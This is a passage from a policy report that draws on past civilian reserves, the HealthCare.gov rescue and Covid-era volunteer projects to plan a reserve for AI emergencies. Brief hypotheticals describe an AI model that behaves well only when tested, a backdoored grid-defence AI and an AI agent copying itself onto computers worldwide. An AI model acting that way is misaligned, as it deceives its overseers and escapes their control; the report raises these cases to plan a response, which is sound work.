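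Active members received at least eight weeks of training a year and could spend up to 60% of their time on missions of three to six months, according to the Civilian Response Corps. Standby members were much less ready. In 2007, GAO found that they were supposed to take five courses, but that the State Department's training institute could not handle the 1,500 volunteers the department planned to add in 2009. Members without a security clearance had to apply for one after they were called up, according to the Corps' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even at early 2026 speeds, a Secret clearance takes almost three times as long as the 30 days' notice.

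The people who did go seem to have been useful. By October 2007 the pilot had sent active members to seven places, including Sudan, Lebanon and Haiti, and GAO recorded favourable reports from the coordinating office, State's regional bureaus and the department's inspector general. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Office of the Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization* (2007) was more restrained. It found that the office's contributions to crises were at most "incremental", but that colleagues had welcomed them.

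The corps was at its best in two later missions, one of them in Kyrgyzstan. In February 2010, the State Department's bureau for South and Central Asia asked the coordinating office to help plan a long-term strategy for the country. The office's planners therefore already knew Kyrgyzstan when protesters overthrew its government in April. The office helped develop a six-month stabilisation plan, then sent 18 of its own staff and 17 corps members to help carry it out.

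In November 2011, the American ambassador to Liberia asked for help after gunmen killed one person and wounded eight at an election rally. The State Department sent one criminal investigator, a corps member from the Justice Department, to guide a Liberian commission. The commission's investigators interviewed scores of people and found a video in which they and the American identified three gunmen, including a senior member of the presidential guard and a uniformed policeman. The Congressional Research Service's *In Brief* (2012) takes this account from a speech by Rick Barton, who ran the bureau that sent the investigator and had an interest in telling a success story. Still, one specialist with a clear task probably did more there than a large team with a vague task could have.

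### Why the corps shrank

The State Department's regional bureaus normally lead the response to foreign crises, and they had little wish to share that role. In 2007 the department's Office of Inspector General found that the coordinating office was usually sidelined, partly because others could not see what it would add. Some senior officials thought the office's approach was "bureaucratically overreaching and overly theoretical". The office had no permanent head for five months in 2006, and agencies that had once supported it took back staff they had lent.

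The State Department had about 300 people on standby in 2007, roughly 90 employees and 210 retirees, but had sent standby members to only two operations. According to GAO, the department had trouble getting employees released from their usual offices because managers did not want to be short of staff or lose their best people. Officials had also never agreed on what counted as a stabilisation and reconstruction operation, which made it hard to determine how many people the corps needed or what skills they should have.

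Even so, planners set large targets. A consultants' study for State found that the reserve tier alone would need at least 3,550 people, and a 2008 study from the National Defense University called for 10,000. At the time of GAO's review, State had filled 10 of the 15 posts in its active unit.

Congress was less convinced. For fiscal 2010 the Obama administration asked for $323 million to build the corps. Congress provided $150 million and later took back $70 million. The Congressional Research Service shows how State divided its part of the remaining money:

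| State Department spending, fiscal 2010 | Congress's original allocation | State's allocation after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Active members' pay | $21.0 million | $22.3 million |
| Training | $15.2 million | $8.6 million |
| Equipment | $25.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Deployments | $26.7 million | $12.3 million |
| Operations support | $8.0 million | $8.4 million |
| Headquarters policy and planning | $21.1 million | $27.2 million |

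The State Department protected salaries and increased spending at headquarters, but cut funding for training people and sending them abroad. Some of this may have been unavoidable, since an employer must pay its staff but can postpone buying vehicles. But the cuts made the Civilian Response Corps less able to show Congress results, and by fiscal 2012 new funding had fallen to $30.3 million, a third of the request.

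The Civilian Response Corps' reserve tier, the part most like today's plans for an AI reserve, never received any money. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that recruiting, training and equipping 2,000 private citizens and local officials would cost $87 million in the first year and $47 million in the second, or $43,500 and then $23,500 per member, before any deployment abroad. The Senate Appropriations Committee said in 2010 that it would consider funding a reserve only after the other tiers had "established a record of effective operations". The administration instead proposed a cheaper Expert Corps, a standby roster of specialists with no right to return to their old jobs.

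In November 2011 the State Department folded the coordinating office into a new Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which began cutting the active tier towards about 50 people. The bureau gave cost as a main reason. The corps was meant to follow American troops into countries after an invasion, but by 2012 officials also thought another large operation of that kind highly unlikely. They wanted a few experts who could help prevent conflicts. The bureau closed the corps's warehouse in Virginia and disposed of its vehicles and radios, so rebuilding the corps would have meant buying the equipment again.

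The new bureau had the same problem as the old office. The Washington Examiner's *Key John Kerry adviser runs State Department’s redundant, mission-less ‘conflict’ bureau* reports that a later inspection found its mission almost identical to that of the Office of Transition Initiatives at USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. The inspection also found that some ambassadors avoided working with the bureau because they thought it ignored rules. Staff turnover reached 54% between February 2012 and August 2013. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations* recommended, among other things, that the bureau ask the rest of the department and other agencies for their views before choosing where to work.

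The USAID office, which had run projects in unstable countries since 1994, fared much better. It roughly doubled between 2009 and 2012, from just over 80 staff and contracted experts to about 170, so the government was still interested in sending civilians to these countries.

The idea of a diplomatic reserve has also survived. A House bill in the current U.S. Congress would create a Diplomatic Reserve Corps at the State Department, with trained members available for active service when needed.

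### Names on a humanitarian roster

International aid organisations use standby rosters because no agency could afford to employ everyone it might need after an earthquake or during an epidemic. The rosters differ mainly in who must approve a deployment.

The Norwegian Refugee Council runs NORCAP, which recruits individual experts and lends them to the United Nations and other organisations. UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination teams consist largely of emergency managers whose governments or organisations release them for short missions, and the UN aims to have a team on its way within 12 to 48 hours. The World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network is a partnership of institutions, such as laboratories and public health institutes, that offer their specialists when an outbreak begins. When a government or institution is the member, it can arrange staff leave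 in advance, much as security firms do in the EU's cyber reserve. It can still refuse to send staff if it needs them at home, as is likely in a pandemic.

On its own, a 48-hour deployment target is a poor measure of a roster because it covers only the people who go. A manager also needs to know what share of the people asked said yes, and what share of requests the roster filled with someone suitable. If a manager asked 20 people and two left the next day, the average deployment time would easily meet the target, even though 90% had declined or not replied.

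Even a roster's headcount can be unreliable. The US Medical Reserve Corps enrols volunteers before an emergency to support state and local health services. Its leaders told GAO that these volunteers were essential during the Covid-19 pandemic. But in 2025 GAO recommended that the health department develop a way to make sure volunteer data were up to date, and the department agreed. People move, change jobs and retire without telling a roster manager, so fewer people are usually available than an old list shows.

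In 2007 the State Department aimed to have up to a quarter of the standby corps ready to deploy at any one time, so a list of 2,000 would supply at most 500 people. At the same rate, a government that wanted 50 AI evaluators ready at any one time would need at least 200 on its roster.

Even that could be optimistic if several obstacles apply to the same people. Suppose the organiser of a 200-person roster of evaluators reaches 160, and half of those are free to come. Employers release half of that group, which leaves 40. If half of the 40 have the right clearance, 20 can start at once, a tenth of the original list. An organiser could get real figures at little cost by calling every member twice a year, without warning, and asking whether they would start on Monday and whether their employer would agree.

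### Use, money or a willing host

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) has lasted 75 years, while the Civilian Response Corps began to shrink within four years of its launch. The most obvious explanation is how often each was used. EIS officers investigate outbreaks throughout their two years in the program, but very few of the corps's standby members were ever deployed.

This explanation fits the active tier less well, because State cut that tier too, even though its members were often abroad. Small emergencies are excellent training, but they do not by themselves secure a programme's future. Frequent use is not always necessary for readiness, either. Minnesota's Guard cyber unit was ready for the attack on Saint Paul although it had never before deployed to an attack in its own state.

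Steady funding also matters, because CDC can pay its EIS officers even when there is no epidemic and have a trained class ready when one begins. The Civilian Response Corps had an annual budget too, but Congress had approved it with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and support weakened as officials stopped expecting similar wars. But regular funding did not protect EIS in February 2025, when officials could have dismissed a whole class even though the programme had money and work to do.

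The best explanation for the difference is whether the recipients wanted the help. State health departments ask CDC for officers, and former officers lead epidemiology in more than a third of the states. EIS therefore has supporters across the country who know what it does, which may be why the threatened dismissals caused such an uproar. The Civilian Response Corps depended on regional bureaus that saw it as a rival. It did its best work in Kyrgyzstan and Liberia, where a bureau and an ambassador had asked for it, as Saint Paul had asked for the Guard.

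This comparison rests on a few cases, and the causes are hard to separate. Health departments may want EIS officers because decades of regular use have shown they are good. Outbreaks are also common, while Washington could choose whether to help rebuild another country. If serious AI failures are rare, an AI reserve will have fewer chances to win supporters than EIS had.

OPM's planned AI reserve would serve other agencies, but they will have seen little reason to want its members if they first meet them during a crisis. OPM could start with 10 or 20 specialists and offer them for one to three weeks whenever an agency has a puzzling AI failure, as CDC does with outbreaks. Each case would train the specialists and introduce them to the agency's staff. If hardly any agencies had asked for them after a year, OPM would know this before paying to clear and train 500 people.

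## The HealthCare.gov rescue and the digital-service teams that followed

In October 2013 the White House gathered a small team of engineers in about a week, with no reserve or roster to draw on, to help the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) fix its failing new website, HealthCare.gov. The site was supposed to let people buy health insurance in states that had not set up their own marketplaces. Six weeks after the team started, the site worked for most visitors. The government has since tried several times to keep engineers like these on its staff.

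### A website that enrolled six people

The site opened on 1 October, and outages began within two hours. About 250,000 people were using it at once, five times the number CMS had expected. Only six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day, according to the US health department's inspector general, whose staff interviewed 86 officials and contractors (HHS OIG, 2017).

Besides heavy traffic, HealthCare.gov had a bottleneck in its account system. The contractor QSSI had made the system too small because it did not know that every visitor would have to use it. The bottleneck also made it hard for programmers at CGI Federal, the main contractor, to reach and repair the software behind it. CMS and its contractors ran separate command centres, and each contractor could monitor only its own systems. People repairing the site often learned from CNN that it was down.

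The federal government also shut down for lack of funding on the morning of the launch. Key CMS offices kept about a third of their staff, and outsiders could not come in to help until the shutdown ended on 17 October.

### From phone call to first repair

Most of the dates below come from Brill (2014), in *Obama's Trauma Team*, a TIME article based on interviews with the rescuers.

| Date (2013) | Event |
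|---|---|
| 1 October | The site opens and the government shuts down |
| 11 October | Todd Park, the White House chief technology officer, calls engineers in Chicago |
| 17 October | The shutdown ends |
| 18 October | The first seven members start work and have monitoring running that night |
| 22 October | Average page-loading time falls from eight seconds to two |
| 23 October | The team promises a working site by the end of November |
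| 24 October | Twice-daily meetings begin |
| 27–31 October | Two equipment failures take the site down for 77 hours in total |
| 1 December | CMS announces that it has met the target |

Park recruited mainly through personal contacts. The Chicago engineers had worked on President Obama's 2012 campaign, and Mikey Dickerson, who kept large systems running at Google, happened to be visiting them when Park called. Five days later Park reached Paul Smith, who was raising money for a start-up in San Francisco. Smith (2023) lists the people involved on the first day as Park, two other government employees and four outsiders, including Dickerson, who joined by speakerphone.

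Jeff Zients, whom Obama had put in charge, found others by emailing a venture capitalist at six on a Saturday morning. Mike Abbott, who had repaired Twitter's systems, flew to Washington two days later. Smith and Brill together name ten technologists who had joined by late November, and Dickerson brought in more people he knew from Google.

The team spent its first day in a van, visiting CMS and its contractors in Washington, Maryland and Virginia. Its members found that nobody could see how the servers were coping. Close to midnight, a CMS official agreed to let them bypass the usual release process and install a commercial monitoring tool on some of the servers. CMS already owned licences for it. Delays and errors showed up on a screen within moments. (Brill describes five hours of coding instead, but the result is the same in both accounts.)

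The readings showed that the site searched its main database every time a visitor needed information. This was a basic mistake, because the site could have kept the most requested data in a faster store called a cache. Adding a cache produced the improvement of 22 October.

The formula for useful days gives 40 for the 61 days from 1 October to 1 December, because the team arrived after 17 days and took four more to make its first large improvement. The cleared reservist in the earlier example would supply almost exactly as many in a 60-day window. But Smith arrived two days after Park's call without having prepared in advance, so a reserve could hardly have brought him sooner. The delay came from the shutdown and from the time the White House took to learn how bad the problems were.

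### What the newcomers did and what the contractors did

Dickerson held meetings at 10:00 and 18:30 every day, including weekends. He posted three rules outside the control room: people were there to solve problems, not to assign blame; whoever knew most about an issue should speak, whatever their rank; and the team should concentrate on whatever would hurt the site in the next 24 to 48 hours. In mid-November, when an engineer admitted that he had probably caused a brief outage, Dickerson demanded a round of applause for him.

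CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) gives most of the figures for the site before and after the repairs:

| Measure | Before | End of November |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 8 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Pages that failed | About 6% | About 0.75% |
| Time the site was working | 42.9% (week to 2 November) | 95.1% |
| Software fixes completed | About 100 (by 2 November) | More than 400 |
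| Simultaneous users it could handle | "Maybe a few thousand", by one engineer's estimate | 50,000 |

The rise in working time is less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from equipment that stopped failing. Both of the late October equipment failures fell in the week to 2 November, and they account for about 80% of that week's downtime by Brill's figures, or about 60% by HHS OIG's. HHS OIG also gives a lower figure for the site's capacity on 1 December, at least 35,000 users.

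December traffic was a stricter test. On 23 December 129,000 people enrolled, compared with fewer than 27,000 in the whole of October.

The newcomers deserve credit for the monitoring, the cache and the meetings, and for diagnosing some stubborn faults. When the system that gave each applicant an identification number became overloaded, Smith recognised a kind of database problem he had seen in almost every earlier job, and wrote a patch with the contractors' developers. The team had to remove the first version because it produced numbers that were the wrong length for insurance companies.

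Contractors probably did most of the repairs. Dozens of their engineers worked through the list of faults, and the hosting company, Terremark, expanded the site's computing capacity. The added capacity seems to have mattered a great deal. The number of completed fixes did not rise in the week to 9 November, then rose by more than 300 in three weeks, and HHS OIG found that progress accelerated once Terremark's expansion eased the capacity shortage in mid-November.

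Brill credits a team under Jini Kim, a former Google engineer, with cutting the error rate from 6% to 0.5%. But CMS's weekly figures show that the rate had already fallen to about 1% when she arrived on 21 November.

CMS also reorganised the work. One official told HHS OIG, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." CMS made QSSI responsible for coordinating all the contractors, a job nobody had formally held, and assigned technical staff by skill regardless of who employed them. The board that approved system changes, which had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, began meeting daily.

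It is unclear how much the site would have improved without the team, because CMS's own staff returned from the shutdown the day before the team started. The best evidence that the team helped comes from its first night. CMS and its contractors had gone 17 days without a shared view of the servers, and the team produced one in under 24 hours.

Government rules prevented the outsiders from volunteering for long, so QSSI put them on its payroll as hourly workers. This took days, whereas most of the federal hiring routes described earlier take weeks or months. Dickerson billed for an average of 17.5 hours a day over nine weeks and hallucinated from lack of sleep, according to Nextgov's *Mikey Dickerson on failures and fixes* (2015). Nobody could keep up those hours through a year-long crunch time.

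### The US Digital Service

In 2014 the White House set up the US Digital Service to do similar work permanently, with Dickerson as its head. More than a thousand people applied for ten posts. By March 2015 the service had met with 22 agencies and identified about 60 projects that needed attention, far more than it could take on. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) counted 13 projects at 11 agencies.

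GAO also asked agencies to rate the help. The average score was 4.67 out of 5, and one respondent said the service had answered a request within hours and quickly understood the agency's systems (Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016)). Satisfied clients are a good sign, but their scores are not evidence of how the projects would have gone without help. GAO concluded that the service could not fully measure its performance, partly because some of its goals did not describe results (Nextgov's *18F, USDS lack performance and accountability measures* (2016)).

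GAO also complained that digital teams inside agencies needed clearer instructions on how to involve chief information officers, who are responsible for agencies' technology. Bypassing these officials may be worthwhile for six weeks in an emergency, but a permanent team that does so will antagonize the people who have to run its systems afterwards, much as the Civilian Response Corps antagonized the State Department's regional bureaus.

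A surge can leave longer-term work undone, as it did at HealthCare.gov. The rescuers repaired the existing software because starting again would have taken too long. CMS's developers later replaced the login system and the application form with support from USDS. About 85% of people then completed an application, up from 55%, according to USDS's own account, *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov*.

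On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed the unit the United States DOGE Service and made it the home of his Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. The next month, 21 of the old service's remaining engineers and other staff resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. The president's backing had given the service access to agencies, and a later president could use the same backing for a different purpose. An AI reserve that depended on the White House for its access could be redirected in the same way.

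### Hiring technologists in bulk

Later programmes recruited more people, but mostly for ordinary government work. Despite its name, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge was a year-long recruitment drive. It brought in about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, or about 21 a month.

The US Digital Corps is smaller and takes people early in their careers. Its 2024 cohort had 70 fellows. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's property and technology, employed the fellows and lent them to agencies after asking both sides for their preferences. The class that graduated in July 2026 was the programme's largest (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

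OPM announced the far larger US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It wanted about 1,000 fellows a year, with the first starting in spring 2026 and a full cohort in place by September. The first application period closed on 2 February. FedScoop reported how many people had started work:

| Date (2026) | Engineers at work |
|---|---|
| May | 10, with roughly 200 hired |
| June | About 60 |
| 17 November | About 500 |

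A 90-day crisis that began when applications closed would have ended on 3 May, with at most ten of these people in place. The programme then sped up, averaging more than 80 new starters a month between June and November. In May, about 190 people had been hired but were still waiting for their first day, so recruitment was not the main obstacle.

OPM had expected to hire quickly because Tech Force uses Schedule A, which spares agencies the usual rating and ranking of applicants. But Schedule A does not shorten clearances, and agencies still have to onboard the people they hire, a process that Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, described in June as lengthy. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. His employer temporarily put him on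 leave over the post.

Another cause may be that OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but individual agencies must hire them and pay them from their own budgets. The Presidential Management Fellows programme worked in a similar way until 2025, and over its last ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal post. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that OPM match candidates to agencies, as new doctors are matched to American hospitals, and that Congress fund this.

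In June 2026 OPM added War Force, a branch for the Defense Department. Recruits serve for two years and must be able to get a Secret or Top Secret clearance (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, OPM promised a campaign to attract hundreds of applicants, with a deadline of 10 July. OPM does not appear to have published how many War Force engineers have started, but its director, Scott Kupor, plans more branches for particular departments (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

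Tech Force could still be useful in an emergency, because its 500 engineers already have federal jobs and computer accounts. Unlike members of the proposed part-time Tech Force Reserve, they would not need permission from an outside employer to help. But most are early in their careers, and their projects involve installing AI tools and modernising old systems more than testing advanced models. OPM could at least record which of them know how to evaluate a model, and ask agencies now whether they would release these engineers in a crisis.

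Former fellows might also return in a crisis if the government made it easy. A new House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The Institute for Law & AI proposes a similar change by executive order, which would give former fellows three years to return without competing against the public.

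### Which conditions an AI emergency would share

HealthCare.gov was broken in ways that experienced engineers had seen many times. Dickerson called the faults "simple problems with simple solutions" and told a conference audience that any of them could have done the work. Some AI emergencies would also involve familiar tasks. If hackers stole a model's weights, for example, good security engineers would know how to look for the breach. A backdoor in the AI system that protects a power grid would be much harder to remove, because specialists might first have to work out how to find it.

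The rescuers could also see within minutes whether a change had helped, and most mistakes did little harm. On 20 November they put a new patch on the live site with almost no testing, which was reasonable because the site was already effectively down. In an AI crisis, a repair may seem to work only because the model behaves well when tested, and an untested change to a power grid's defences could cause a blackout.

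CMS could let outsiders into its servers after one phone call because the government owned HealthCare.gov. A federal agency could do the same with its own AI system if the outsiders had the necessary clearances, but an AI company would have to agree to let them into its systems. Abbott told Brill that he first checks whether the existing staff want help, because without their cooperation, writing new software is simpler than understanding the old. The developer's cooperation would matter even more in an AI crisis, because nobody could train a replacement for a leading model in a few weeks.

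Google could spare Dickerson until January because it had no emergency of its own, but AI companies whose models all shared a flaw would each have one. Even with plenty of volunteers, Zients could not get ten coders to finish in a day a repair that would take one coder ten days. This is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

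The organisational repairs would be the easiest to copy, and they cost far less than a reserve. An agency that relies on an AI system can install monitoring that an outside engineer could read, name who would run a response, and decide who may give outsiders access. Obama met his officials almost daily in the first weeks of October 2013, but they could not reliably tell him whether the site was working.

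## Volunteer technical efforts in emergencies

The White House took a week to gather the engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov, and a contractor then had to put them on its payroll. Volunteers can start sooner because nobody has to hire them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, thousands of programmers and researchers began working on the emergency without being asked. Some were useful within a day, but others spent months on work that no hospital could use.

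### Phoning pharmacies for vaccine

In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had injected only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received, which put it 49th among the states. Eligible people were phoning dozens of clinics and pharmacies to find a dose. Patrick McKenzie, an American technologist in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that somebody build a website listing where the vaccine was, and offered to pay for the servers. He became chief executive of the resulting project, VaccinateCA, and tells its history in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

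Karl Yang, who worked in tech, saw the tweet and set up a chat server. About ten coordinators worked through the night, compiling lists of healthcare providers and building the site. In the morning McKenzie phoned a Walgreens in San Francisco and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine. The pharmacist had none but answered without asking who was calling, so the team knew that anyone could collect this information. That day more than 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places with vaccine.

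Calling up volunteers therefore took only hours, and callers needed little training beyond a script. Some pharmacy chains played a recorded message that their pharmacists had no information about the vaccine. The coordinators taught callers to press 4 and ask the pharmacist anyway.

The coordinators also used early results to decide whom to call next. On the fourth day, several Safeway stores in a row had vaccine, which suggested that the chain was supplying all its pharmacies, so volunteers called the other Safeways next. The state's official site, My Turn, opened in late January but could not show available appointments until early March, about seven weeks after the volunteers' first calls.

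An official working on vaccine distribution had warned McKenzie that a wrong listing could send elderly people on a wasted trip. The objection was fair, but each error affected one pharmacy, and another call could correct it. The team also removed any pharmacy that asked. Five days later the same official offered to help, and the governor's office later sent the project more volunteers.

In April the VaccinateCA team launched a national site, Vaccinate The States. Simon Willison, one of the team's engineers, described the site in his weekly notes. Marginal Revolution's *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022) says the project was Google's best source on where to find vaccine, and later the US government's best source as well.

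The number of lives it saved is much less certain. McKenzie wrote in 2022 that the project had enabled healthcare providers to save "many thousands of lives". He later estimated, in Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, that it "probably" saved a few thousand. Both estimates come from McKenzie, who ran the project. Most people who found a dose through the site would have found one eventually, so the benefit depends on how much sooner they got it.

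As a rough check, suppose that vaccinating 1,000 people over 65 two weeks sooner prevents one death, which is close to the risk at California's January peak. The volunteers would then have had to speed up three million such vaccinations by two weeks to save 3,000 lives. A project that supplied Google might conceivably have done that, but Covid deaths fell quickly after January, so speeding up later vaccinations would have saved fewer lives.

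### Diagnostic AI that no hospital could use

In 2020, researchers around the world rushed to build AI models to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Many were academics who had switched from other work. Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues reviewed the results in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a further quality check. None of the models in those 62 papers was fit for clinical use.

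The same errors kept recurring:

- **Misleading comparisons.** Several teams compared adults who had Covid-19 with children aged one to five who had ordinary pneumonia. A model could score well simply by telling adults from children.
- **Duplicate images.** Teams merged public collections that already contained some of the same scans. A model could then meet an image in its test that it had seen in training. Roberts and colleagues call these collections "Frankenstein datasets".
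- **No outside test.** Most teams tested a model on images from the same sources as its training data, so they could not tell whether it would work in another hospital.
- **Missing details.** Many papers did not describe the patients or methods well enough for anyone to repeat the work.

Careful teams also made mistakes. Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review in 2021 that Driggs's group had trained a model on scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sickest patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict severe illness from a patient's position.

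These researchers had technical skill and plenty of images, but many had no doctor to spot an absurd comparison and no hospital that had asked for the model and would test it on new patients. VaccinateCA's callers could find a mistake by calling again, but a flawed model could look excellent until somebody examined its data. Volunteers testing a failing AI system could be misled in the same way. For example, a high score would be poor evidence that the system was safe if the test questions had been in its training data.

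### Volunteers whom hospitals could use

Some groups avoided this problem by working with institutions from the start. US Digital Response, which former government technologists helped found in March 2020, matched volunteers with state and local governments that asked for help. Four security specialists founded the CTI League the same month to protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

The CTI League vetted volunteers before admitting them. According to its *Inaugural Report* (2020), it had about 1,400 members in 76 countries after a month. They had found more than 2,000 security weaknesses in healthcare organisations and helped take down 2,833 websites and other online assets that criminals were using. The number of attacks this work prevented is unknown.

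Volunteers could look for exposed hospital systems from outside, without passwords or patient records. They passed each warning to the hospital or to a national cyber-response team, whose staff had the authority to fix the problem. So the league avoided much of the vetting and training that members of formal cyber reserves need before they can work inside a damaged network, but it still depended on the hospital having someone who could act on the warning.

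### Ukraine's IT Army

Offensive cyber work raises harder questions about law and accountability. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel listed 31 Russian targets, including banks, energy companies and government sites. Volunteers could use simple tools to help flood these sites with traffic. The channel soon had about 300,000 subscribers, though many may only have watched.

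Stefan Soesanto of ETH Zurich concluded in *The IT Army of Ukraine* (2022) that the public volunteers were one part of the IT Army, and that an in-house team, probably of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff, carried out the more complex operations. Volunteers could see whether a Russian bank's website had gone down, but not whether this affected the war. A site usually recovers once the attack traffic stops.

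Many of the targets were civilian. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this applies to cyber operations too. In 2023 two of its advisers published eight rules for civilian hackers, the first of which forbids directing cyberattacks at civilian objects. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can also lose their legal protection from attack. A volunteer in Britain or the United States could also be breaking domestic computer-crime law, even if a Ukrainian minister invited them to take part.

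If an AI agent had copied itself onto computers around the world, volunteers might try to shut it down by breaking into those computers, many of which would belong to uninvolved companies. They could destroy evidence, disable a hospital's systems or interfere with an official response. Volunteers could safely report where copies were running, but someone with legal authority should decide what to do about each one.

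### ALERT's list of reservists

VaccinateCA and the CTI League formed after their emergencies had begun. In April 2022 Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit proposed ALERT, the on-call team mentioned earlier, so that a private group would be ready before an emergency began. Their essay, *Case for emergency response teams*, drew on Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer research group that had advised governments and international bodies during the pandemic. The group worked mainly because its core members already knew each other, and its main shortage was project managers, especially ones who also understood research.

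ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists. Each would be more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. Their yearly exercises would last 7 to 14 days and use a simulated crisis or a minor real one. A small staff would watch for emergencies and maintain a legal body that could hire people and spend money immediately.

By October 2022 ALERT had some initial funding, a board and about 50 candidate reservists, up from about 40 earlier. It was well into its search for a director, having done 30 interviews and trials. One volunteer wrote that month that he had heard nothing since signing up and had just signed up again. Leech apologised and said he was leaving confirmations to the future director.

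No director took over. Leech said in 2024 that ALERT had remained five people and a list of contacts "to the end", and that the main obstacle had been trying to find a leader and funding at the same time. A strong candidate has little reason to take a job that may have no budget, and a funder wants to know who will run the organisation. Joel Becker, who later gave money to ALERT's successor, understood that the large funder Open Philanthropy set a very high bar for leaders of such projects, though he warned that he might be misremembering (comments on Manifund's *ALERT*). Another commenter suspected that ALERT had started too big, but Leech disagreed because it had always had so few people.

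### Sentinel's forecasters and reserve

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived the idea on a smaller budget. He and his colleague Misha Yagudin foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. In Sentinel's history of the project, Sempere recalls that they made about $19,000 on prediction markets but could not get enough people out of danger. He wanted to pair forecasters who could raise an alarm with a reserve that could respond.

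Sentinel never received ALERT's list. ALERT's organisers instead wrote to the people on it with a link to a new form, and most of them never signed up. Sentinel started again and had recruited nine reservists by 2024. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes the ideal recruit as a "capable stray", meaning an able person without an ordinary job who can drop other work. Recruiting such people avoids having to get employers to release staff, but it excludes almost everyone at a frontier AI company.

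Sentinel called some of the reservists together in 2024, when Iran attacked Israel. The forecasters had warned of the attack a week ahead and again the day before. The reservists learned how to assemble faster but took no action. Sempere later wrote that he was far more confident that Sentinel could foresee a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than that it could do anything about one.

Unlike VaccinateCA, which had a task and found people for it overnight, Sentinel could not find a task for the people it had ready. Experienced researchers have had the same trouble. In a comment on ALERT's proposal, Peter Wildeford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities said that his group had moved five people to full-time Covid work in March 2020. The group then kept only one of them on that work for another six months, because it had found no opportunities better than its normal work.

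By November 2025, Sentinel's leaders were writing about the reserve in the past tense. Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, still liked the idea of having people on call but called their original approach too limiting and hard to expand. They had put less effort into emergency response that year because they lacked money. They had raised $700,000 of a budget of about $1.6 million and had assigned none of that $700,000 to emergency response. They hoped to replace the reserve with a system that would send alerts and record volunteers' skills when they signed up.

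| Proposed item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Alert system, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
| Head of emergency response, for one year | $150,000 |
| Fund that could release money within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |
| Total | $425,000 |

Sentinel's forecasting newsletter grew from 552 subscribers to 3,936 in a year. The forecasters were still publishing in April 2026, when a weekly roundup by Sempere (2026) gave a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. In March 2026, Sentinel still described itself on the newsletter's website as both a foresight team and an emergency response team. But there is no public sign of a drill, an activation or new money for the reserve since the 2025 appeal. Some of the nine would probably still answer a call from Sempere, but Sentinel does not appear to have a trained reserve in 2026.

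Part of the difference is money. People read the forecasts every week, and some pay for them, while a reserve may produce nothing for years. The forecasters also practice constantly, as CDC's disease detectives do.

### Which tasks suit volunteers

Volunteers did best when the work could be split into small pieces, mistakes were easy to find, nobody needed secret information, and someone was waiting for the result.

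| Effort | Small, separate pieces | Errors easy to find | No secret access needed | Someone waiting for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccinateCA | One call per pharmacy | Yes, by phoning again | Yes | People seeking vaccine |
| Covid imaging models | One model per team | No, reviewers had to examine the data | Mostly, with public scans | Few hospitals had asked |
| CTI League | One weakness at a time | Usually, by checking the system again | Mostly | Hospitals and response teams |
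| Ukraine's IT Army | One target at a time | Outages visible, military value unclear | Yes, for the public volunteers | A government ministry |
| Sentinel's 2024 call-up | No task found | – | – | – |

The fourth condition, having a user ready for the result, is the easiest to overlook. The Covid imaging teams could divide up their work and get data without secret access, but few had a hospital ready to use what they produced. The user does not have to be an official, since patients wanted VaccinateCA's list before the state did.

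If a popular AI model began giving dangerous medical advice in some languages after an update, volunteers could ask the public version a fixed set of questions in 50 languages, with two people recording each answer separately. Others could phone clinics to ask whether they used the model. The developer would then know which languages and clinics to focus on, but its own staff would have to find the cause inside the model. Volunteers would be a bad choice for testing a stolen model that could help design a pathogen, because each extra person with a copy would add to the danger, and a successful test could itself produce harmful instructions.

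A government could prepare for suitable cases without keeping a roster of volunteers. It could name an office to receive volunteers' findings, publish a standard form for reporting them, and set legal limits on what volunteers may test. An AI company could do the same for its own models and give volunteers free access to the public versions during an emergency.

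## Brooks's law: when adding people slows urgent work

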